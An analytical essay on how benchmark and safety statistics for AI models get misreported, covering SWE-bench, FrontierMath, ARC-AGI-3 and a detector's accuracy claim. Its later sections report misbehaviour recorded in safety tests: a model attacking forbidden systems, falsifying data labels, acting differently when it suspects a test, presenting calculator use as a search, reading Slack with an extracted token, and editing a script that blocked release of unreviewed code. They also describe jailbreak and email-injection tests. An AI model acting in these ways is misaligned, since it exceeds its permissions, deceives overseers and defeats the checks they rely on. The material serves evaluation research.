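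Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs, so most scores can't be checked against a second measurement. Among pairs that several parties had reported, Reuel and colleagues found that results differed by more than their 5% threshold in 7.2%. When they compared scores for the same measure from different organizations, the results differed by more than that threshold in 94 of 181 cases (52%). A model that "failed" one test might therefore have passed another with different settings.

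Of 524 papers in *Frontier Lag* that had readable full text and tested models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether that mode was on. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the way it was run.

A claim that "language models fail at legal reasoning" generalizes from the questions as well as from the models. For Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and recorded how the builders had chosen the items:

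| Method | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Picking items deliberately to cover a defined range of tasks | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Filtering a larger set by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Taking whatever data was readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Drawing at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Of the benchmarks, 12.3% used only readily available data and 27.0% combined it with other methods, for a total of 39.3%. Bean and colleagues mention only the 27.0% in their recommendations, so readers who quote that figure will understate how many benchmarks used such data.

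Random sampling, which most confidence intervals assume, was the only method used in just 7.0% of these benchmarks. Using readily available data is especially risky. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on average, on a scale like the one above). The review covers only papers published through 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

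### When old failures pass for current ones

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021, revised 2022) describes how researchers make AI seem less capable than it is by citing the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. Many other warnings about broad claims concern the opposite mistake, hype.

Bowman's main example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who altered the passages in a reading test in ways that did not fool people. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same altered passages. Yet a 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and others made similar statements.

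Some of this comes from the ordinary pace of research. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None tested a model released after the summer of 2019, and five tested only BERT. A reader of the literature would have been comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

Tests designed to be hard for a particular model add to the problem. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero. The score reflects how the builders chose the questions, and similar models will probably do badly too.

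Findings of failure also go out of date faster than findings of success. Bowman points out that developers try to preserve earlier models' abilities and fix their failures. The claim "language models cannot pass this exam" may therefore become false with the next release, while "a language model can pass this exam" will usually hold for later leading models. So even if positive and negative papers test equally old models, as the *Frontier Lag* data suggest, the negative ones are more likely to mislead readers about what AI can do now.

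Bowman worries that underclaiming will weaken valid warnings. A company that sees a system doing its job well has little reason to trust researchers who say it cannot, and may ignore them when they show that the system is biased. People who underestimate current systems will also be less prepared for the effects of more capable ones.

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the testers designed the test to trick it or a similar model. The electrocardiogram team could write: "Six models released between March 2023 and February 2025 scored below 75% on a standard set of recordings. We did not test the best models available in January 2026."

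### What would justify a claim about the whole class

A paper can draw a sound conclusion about every model in a class without testing them all if the models share a feature that is enough on its own to produce the result. For example, a model that finished training in June and has no access to outside information can't reliably report the result of a football match played in July, whoever built it.

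A shared architecture is rarely enough by itself to justify generalizing a result from one model to another. Bowman compares BERT with DeBERTa, a later model with a nearly identical architecture. On a commonsense test that requires working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa scored 96%, so the architecture was not the reason BERT failed.

An argument about all models that share a training method can be valid and still support fewer conclusions than people draw from it. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it. But the argument doesn't predict how well such a system will translate or answer questions, because those tasks involve only text. It also doesn't settle whether models that learn from images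 as well can learn meaning. Later papers still cited it as evidence that particular models perform badly.

Without a proof, researchers need to test a broad set of models to support a claim about all of them. Rogers and Luccioni cite a 2022 evaluation by Liang and colleagues in which all 30 language models tested were sensitive to prompt formatting, and note similar later reports for newer models, including GPT-4. These findings support a class-level claim much better than the six electrocardiogram results do, though they can't establish that every future model will behave the same way.

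A strong case that all models share a failure would include large and small models from several developers, including the best available at the time. The researchers would use settings that give each model a fair chance, and check whether the failure shrinks as models become more capable. They should also test the proposed cause. For example, if they think models misspell words because models process text in chunks of several letters, they could train two models that differ only in whether they read chunks or single letters. If the researchers are right, the single-letter model should make far fewer mistakes.

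They could then predict how an unreleased model will do, and test it on release. A correct prediction would be better evidence than another failure by an old model.

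## Cases in which a published figure changed its denominator

Individual cases show how a percentage ends up with the wrong denominator (the total it is a percentage of) and how much difference that makes. They can't be used to estimate how often authors claim more than they tested, because a case is found only when somebody checks a figure against its source, and nobody counts the figures that people repeat correctly. An audit of many papers, like *Frontier Lag*, can provide that estimate.

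### Flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the project's code, and must write a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and dropped the ones with serious problems. By early 2026 scores were rising more slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

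OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require details that a correct fix doesn't need, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests check for features that the task description leaves out. The other seven have various faults.

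The 82 flawed tasks are 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks and 16.4% of all 500 tasks in the benchmark. The 16.4% is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. If all of those were flawed too, the share would be 88.8%. The 59.4% is a poor guide to the unaudited tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 after a model kept failing them, and a test that rejects correct fixes makes models fail.

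o3's success on the 362 tasks doesn't prove that they are sound. Tests that are too weak accept wrong fixes, so o3 would usually pass a task with that flaw. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites a project called SWE-ABS, whose stricter tests for the benchmark rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 entries. A model may also pass an unfair test because it saw the answer in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter name that the tests required but the task description did not mention.

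OpenAI stated in its opening summary that the 59.4% applied to the audited problems, but others left this out when they repeated the figure. A field guide by Theory Delta lists "59.4% of test cases found flawed" next to the benchmark's name and doesn't mention that only 138 problems were audited. A reader will take 59.4% as the flawed share of the whole benchmark, more than three times the 16.4% that the audit established. The guide also changes the unit from tasks to test cases, although a single task can have many tests.

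*OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* (Moen, 2026) kept part of the restriction on the denominator. Its text applies the 59% figure to problems that OpenAI's models failed, which is nearly right, though o3 may have solved some of the 138 problems in some of its runs. The headline's "failed tests" is harder to interpret, and anyone who shortens it further will probably write "59% of tests".

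Even with the right denominator, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated. Another reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores was that every model it probed could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

The denominator matters more when a reader compares this audit with OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. This time OpenAI gave the results as shares of the whole benchmark.

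| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that got a close review | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks judged flawed | 82 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the reviewed tasks | **59.4%** | 69.9% or 87.1% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | **27.4% or 34.1%** |

With the same denominator for both benchmarks, Pro looks worse than the one it replaced. The figures OpenAI published, shown in bold, use different denominators and make Pro appear to have about half as many flawed tasks. Even with the same denominator, the comparison is rough, because OpenAI selected the tasks for review in different ways, and in July it added a category for tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes.

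The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, applied the July result to the correct set, which was easy because OpenAI's estimate already covered the whole public benchmark. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that leaderboards should publish such audits and a second score on any cleaner subset.

### GPT-5's score on 477 of 500 tasks

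In August 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) discloses that the score leaves out 23 of the 500 tasks, which did not run reliably on the company's computers, and lists all 23. If GPT-5 had failed every one of them, or passed every one, its score on the full benchmark would have been

$$\frac{0.749\times 477}{500}\approx 71.5\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{0.749\times 477+23}{500}\approx 76.1\%.$$

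GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks must lie between these bounds, whatever the 23 tasks are like. The bounds are precise enough for some comparisons. OpenAI reported 69.1% for o3, with the same tasks left out. Even if o3 had passed all 23 and GPT-5 none, GPT-5 would lead by 71.5% to 70.5%. But a competitor with 73% on all 500 tasks could be ahead of GPT-5 or behind it.

The real effect is probably much smaller than the bounds allow, because OpenAI dropped these tasks for a technical reason and not because a model had failed them. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for similar reasons, such as tests that need network access. It calculates in *SWE-bench Verified* that leaving them out would change GPT-5 mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solves every other task and none of the 16. Such a result is unlikely, since at least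 one run on that leaderboard solved 11 of them. Epoch's 16 tasks may not be among OpenAI's 23, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the omission hardly affected GPT-5's score.

Epoch also points out that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. A chart labeled "SWE-bench Verified" may therefore combine scores on 477, 484, 489 and 500 tasks.

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI described progress on the benchmark as a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but did not repeat its earlier note that GPT-5's 74.9% covered only 477 tasks. If the 80.9% covers all 500, the rise on the full benchmark was between 4.8 and 9.4 points, depending on how many of the other 23 tasks GPT-5 would have solved. Epoch's evidence suggests the rise was close to the six points OpenAI implied, so the omission probably did little harm in this case.

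### o3's 25% and 10% on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of them. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch's own test the following April gave a result closer to 10%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. A score of 25% on the smaller set is 45 problems, and 10% on the larger set is 29.

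Suppose the larger set includes all 180 of the earlier problems. A model that solved the same 45 again would score at least 15.5%, even if it failed all 110 new ones. Epoch left ten problems out of the 290 because it had made them public. If all ten were among the 45, the minimum would be 12.1%. Both minimums are above 10%, so the change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Epoch says OpenAI may also have used a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work) or let the model do more computation on each problem. Crouse adds that the model OpenAI tested in December was a prerelease version. OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement contains a third figure for o3, 15.8%, from a test in which the model had only a Python tool. To find out how much each cause contributed, someone would have to vary them one at a time.

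Epoch's SWE-bench score excludes tasks that don't run, but on FrontierMath Epoch has kept problems in the denominator when a developer's server failed, and usually marked them wrong. When xAI's Grok 4 attempted the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, server errors affected eight of them. It answered one correctly, for a score of 2%. Its score would have been 2.5% with the eight left out, or about 19% if it had solved all eight. Epoch publishes the number of errors, so readers can calculate these alternative scores.

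For another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, Epoch avoided this issue by drawing 100 problems at random and retrying each one until it ran. Because the subset was random, the score is a fair estimate for the full set, though with a wider margin of error.

In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the final count was 42% of the original 350 problems. The version released on June 12 corrects 135 of them and removes 12, leaving 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and that the ranking of models stayed much the same.

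All three of o3's scores come from before the revision, so they probably understate what the model could do. As an illustration, if 42% of the problems in Epoch's test were faulty and no model could get credit for those, o3's score of 10% would be about 17% on the sound problems. The corrected problems may be easier or harder than the rest, so an old score can't be reliably converted into a new one without running the model again. Epoch has recalculated scores for some notable models, according to a post reprinted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

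A chart that compares o3's 10% with the 87% that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored on the three easier tiers of the new version would therefore exaggerate the progress between the two models. Most of the difference must still be real, because the repairs could not have raised o3's score anywhere near 87%. The revision matters less for claims about which model is ahead, since it hardly changed the ranking.

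### GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that a model must learn to play without instructions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives the results for each level of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
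|---|---|---|
| Max | **62.7%** | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | **99.9%** |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes while playing. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to carry the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. Both columns use the same set of games, but "Astra's score" could refer to any of 12 configurations.

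The two bold scores are the best in each column, and they come from different effort levels. The harness makes a difference of 45 points at high effort and 36 points at maximum effort. Choosing the best effort level matters a lot with the standard harness, where scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, but very little with the adapter.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its opening paragraph and mentions the harness in a footnote, where OpenAI explains that the harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance. The announcement's table also lists scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but the footnote is attached only to Astra's score. If Opus 5 used the standard harness, Astra's lead over it is 32.5 points when both models use that harness, rather than 69.7.

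ARC Prize argues that the standard harness compares models from different developers under the same conditions, while the adapter tests what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Someone who will use Astra with those features has good reason to prefer the 99.9% score. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. Buntz (2026) also reported both in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* and explained which harness each came from.

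ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 lists 100% for GPT-6.2, which is either a very small improvement on Astra or a very large one, depending on which of Astra's scores it is compared with.

ARC Prize's summary states that Astra needed fewer actions than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels. That result comes from the adapter at maximum effort. The human figure for each level is the median among players who completed it, so it leaves out anyone who gave up and covers a narrower group than the wording suggests. If anything, this exclusion makes Astra look worse, because counting those players as slower than all the finishers would raise the median number of actions.

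### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, took action against the company in 2025. The complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traces the figure to a test on academic text, although Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing.

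Workado had not built the underlying model. Two Norwegian students made it for a bachelor's thesis and published it online with their test results. Sivesind and Winje, in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, report 98.2% accuracy for this model on research abstracts that either people or ChatGPT had written. Workado also advertised the tool for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, but the students had trained it only on text from ChatGPT. According to the FTC, the company never tested whether the accuracy carried over. The students' own results showed that it did not:

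| Texts in the test | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic, by people and AI | Share classified correctly | 98.3%, as Workado advertised it |
| Non-academic, by people and AI | Share classified correctly (best result) | 74.5% |
| Non-academic, by AI only | Share recognized as AI-written | 53.2% |

Workado settled, and the FTC finalized the consent order in August 2025. The company may not advertise the accuracy of its detectors without sound evidence. It must also publish a description of that evidence within a day of making such a claim on its website, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025).

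The FTC then changed a denominator itself in its press release announcing the settlement. It gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on "general-purpose content" and called the tool no better than a coin toss, but the underlying figure, 53.2%, covers only AI-written texts. The corresponding figure for a mix of human and AI texts is 74.5%. The FTC described the set of texts correctly in its official analysis of the order, but the National Law Review repeated the press release's version.

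The difference matters to customers because the tool's accuracy depends on what share of their texts AI wrote. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. At those rates, the tool would be right about 92% of the time for a customer who submits one AI-written text in ten, and about 57% of the time for a customer who submits nine in ten.

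## Developers' safety reports and data from real use

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts in one test and 10.3% in another. OpenAI ran both tests on the model alone, without the product's filters and monitors, so most of the gap probably comes from the prompts.

| Severe biology requests, safe responses | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
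|---|---|---|---|
| General refusal test | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Fixed set of jailbreaks | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |

Other AI models wrote the jailbreaks, with instructions to beat earlier GPT models. Astra did better than Sol on both sets, by 5.5 percentage points on the first and 88 points on the second. Neither set is a sample of what people ask ChatGPT.

### How OpenAI chose the items

OpenAI's main safety test, Production Benchmarks, uses difficult conversations modeled on real ones. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". Because of the test's name, a reader could still mistake its scores for failure rates in the product.

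To measure factual errors, OpenAI reruns ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a mistake by an earlier model. It counts how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The second count favors the new model because, if the users were right, an earlier model made each flagged error at least once. The set also leaves out mistakes that no user noticed. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

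The fixed jailbreaks put the older models at a disadvantage, and OpenAI gives this as the reason for their low scores. Astra may also have had an advantage, because only half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This can't explain much of the result, though, because Astra failed on only 1.8% of the severe biology prompts. Even if all of those failures were in the unfamiliar half, the failure rate for that half would be only 3.6%.

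OpenAI also tests whether models will break rules when tempted. In ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises and hid another flag in the surrounding test system, which the model was not supposed to attack. Sol, at maximum reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of cases, and Astra did so in none.

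### What a rate of zero leaves open

Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI points out that the hacking test involves only two planted services and unusually difficult exercises, so the zero result is limited evidence about other tasks.

Other results in the same card support the warning. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected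 Astra's behavior.

A zero can also come from too few runs of the same test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. At Astra's rate, 100 runs would have an 84% chance of showing no falsification. Apollo also found that Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in about half of its samples at maximum effort, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior are not substantial evidence either way.

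### When the items are another model's failures

Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 50 of 1,000 conversations, including ten where both fail. The two models are equally safe by this measure, but testers can make either one look much safer by choosing which conversations to keep.

| Conversations kept | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
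| The old model's 50 failures | 50 (100%) | 10 (20%) |
| The new model's 50 failures | 10 (20%) | 50 (100%) |
| The 90 on which either model failed | 50 (56%) | 50 (56%) |

A new model can look better on its predecessor's failures even if it is worse overall. If the old model failed on 50 of the 1,000 conversations and the new model failed on 80, including 20 of the same 50, the new model's overall failure rate would be 8%, compared with 5% for the old model. On the old model's 50 failures, however, the new model's rate would be 40%, compared with 100%. A test on only those failures shows how many of them the new model fixed but not how many new ones it introduced, so it doesn't justify the claim "safer than its predecessor".

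The bias in OpenAI's tests is probably smaller than in this example. OpenAI reruns the older models, and a model whose replies vary will not repeat all of its past failures. The test sets also draw on the failures of several models and may include few of Sol's. OpenAI claims only that, in these tests, Astra responds more safely than Sol to "challenging requests drawn from production and adversarial human red-teaming". Shortening this to "safer than its predecessor" leaves out the reference class.

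In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this kind of selection with 18 language models of the time. They removed the questions that were easy for one model from four benchmarks, then tested all the models on the rest. Scores generally fell, but much further for models built on the same base model as the filtering model. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filtering model. Human annotators had disagreed about the right answer to a disproportionate number of the remaining questions. A file of past failures may have a similar problem, because it also includes the grader's mistakes.

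OpenAI was already using hard test sets in April 2025, when its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* included both a standard refusal test and a "challenging" one. On the standard test, o3 responded safely at least 98% of the time in every category, which left little room to measure progress. One category had only 30 prompts, so o4-mini's 93% there meant two failures. By October 2025, OpenAI was attaching the warning about average production traffic to its GPT-5 results, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*.

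In the o3 card, OpenAI also tried to convert scores on a hard set of prompts into a rate for ordinary use. It tested whether the models treated users with typically male and female names differently, using more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown the most bias. It considered these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divided the new models' scores by ten.

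A single divisor works only if the hard set inflates every model's failure rate by the same factor. In the invented example, the old model's 100% has to be divided by 20 to get its true rate of 5%, but the new model's 20% has to be divided by 4 to get its true rate, which is also 5%. Dividing the new model's 20% by 20 would give 1%, a fifth of the true figure.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since developed a method that samples past ChatGPT conversations at random instead of choosing them by their failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues removed the last reply from each sampled conversation and had an unreleased model write a new one. A grading model then counted the unsafe or dishonest replies. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the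 rates.

They did this for several models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. They also had the models' scores on Challenging Prompts, a test made from real prompts that had caused failures before. The table shows four of their 27 comparisons between successive models. The last two columns give rates of unsafe replies per 100,000.

| Category and models | Challenging Prompts | Simulation | Real traffic |
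|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 2.1% → 5.7% | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |

In the first row, GPT-5.1 failed more often than GPT-5 on the hard prompts, but in real use it gave unsafe help only a little over half as often. The failure rate on the hard prompts was about 50 times the rate in real traffic for GPT-5 and about 200 times for GPT-5.1, so dividing both hard-prompt rates by the same number would not have given the real rates. In the extremism row, neither model failed on any of the hard prompts, but the rate in real traffic rose more than fivefold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

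Williams and colleagues focus on the 13 comparisons in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). The Decoder reported that the simulation "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time", but did not mention that this figure covers only large changes. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 (74%) and the hard prompts in 16 (59%). Nobody knows before a release which changes will be large, so the 74% is a better guide to how much a developer can trust the next forecast.

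The hard prompts missed six of the large changes. Three of those misses were in extremism, where every model scored zero on the hard prompts, so they predicted no change. Without those three comparisons, the simulation is right on nine out of ten and the hard prompts on seven out of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. The simulation's clearer advantage is that it estimates actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 7.

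Some errors were far larger. "Calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as the simulation had predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. A much simpler forecast for GPT-5.4 assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation came closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

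### The 54,218 coding tasks

For Astra, OpenAI applied the method to tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It used 54,218 past tasks that involved at least one tool call and whose conversation and files it could recover. Astra and Sol each redid the final turn of every task. Another language model simulated the tools' responses, since giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

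An automated monitor then rated each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at this level or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%), so Astra's rate was 53% lower. "Roughly half as many" is a fair summary of the counts, but if the flags are independent of each other, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%.

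The claim also applies only to serious flags. Flags at levels 1 and 2 fell by less, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, and Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

Because both models did the same tasks and OpenAI did not pick tasks on which Sol had failed, this is much better evidence for "safer than its predecessor" than the hard sets are. However, Astra may have behaved well because it suspected a test. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Suspicion that the models put into words can't explain that remaining difference, but they may not write down everything that affects their behavior.

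The tasks are also a sample of staff use, not public use. Because the two differ, OpenAI considers the results mainly a signal about the risk of using Astra inside the company. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script that had blocked the release of unreviewed code. Planning a holiday with ChatGPT gives the model no such opportunities, but members of the public will also ask for things that OpenAI's engineers never would. The rate of serious misbehavior in public use could therefore be higher or lower than 0.063%, and the improvement over Sol could also differ.

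OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on launch day, describes the tasks as internal but leaves out the warning about public use. Many readers won't know that "internal Codex tasks" means work by the company's own staff, and may assume the halving applies to the product they use.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The rule of three can put an upper limit on the rate of such failures, but it doesn't account for how close the model came to failing in its safe replies.

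Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the near misses. For each test prompt, they estimate the chance that the model gives a forbidden reply, which may be one in a million. The prompts with the highest chances matter most, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain more dangerous ones. If $Q(n)$ is the chance of failure that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they find that for large $n$ it roughly follows

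$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 works once in a million attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 works once in 10,000. The left side of the formula has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and it should fall by a third again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The formula therefore predicts that the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 will work about 0.2% of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen none of them work.

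Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of deployment risk on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% were that close. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

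A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still use such a forecast to judge whether a failure is likely to happen in the first week or only after years of use. Like the rule of three, the method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the researchers generated all the prompts for a substance in the same way and then split them up. Real attackers, however, change their prompts when they see what fails. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while a popular product may receive billions of prompts a day.

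### Rates per user and per message

Even with real traffic, a rate depends on what the developer counts. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress, and gave each estimate both as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
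| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A user counts toward the first column after a single such message, however many other messages they send. The two columns are connected by

$$\text{share of messages} = \text{share of users} \times \frac{\text{flagged messages per affected user}}{\text{messages per average user}}.$$

For psychosis and mania, the fraction is about one seventh. If the average user sends 70 messages a week, an affected user sends about ten with these signs. The published percentages are heavily rounded, so the true number could be as low as about five or as high as about fifteen.

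The same calculation would be misleading for suicide, because the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* opens with the per-user figures, which are the right ones for estimating how many people may need help. A rate of 0.07% means 700 people per million weekly users. The share of messages is more useful for estimating how many messages a monitoring system must handle. Neither figure is a failure rate for ChatGPT, because both describe what users write, not how the model responds.

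Both are also hard to measure. If the true rate is 0.01%, wrongly flagging one message in 10,000 would double the estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that its estimates may change materially and that small differences in method can have a large effect on them.

The choice of unit also matters when no attack succeeds. OpenAI tested an always-on agent that runs on Astra by sending it 166 hostile emails in each of 100 runs, and none of the attacks succeeded. If the 16,600 emails were independent tests, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.02% per email. But all the emails in a run went to the same agent, so a more cautious analyst would count 100 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 3% per run.

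OpenAI's mental-health report also compares hard sets with real traffic. It gives results for an updated version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, along with the estimated reduction in real-world responses that do not fully comply with the company's guidelines.

| Area | Bad responses on the hard set | Reduction on the hard set | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
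| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
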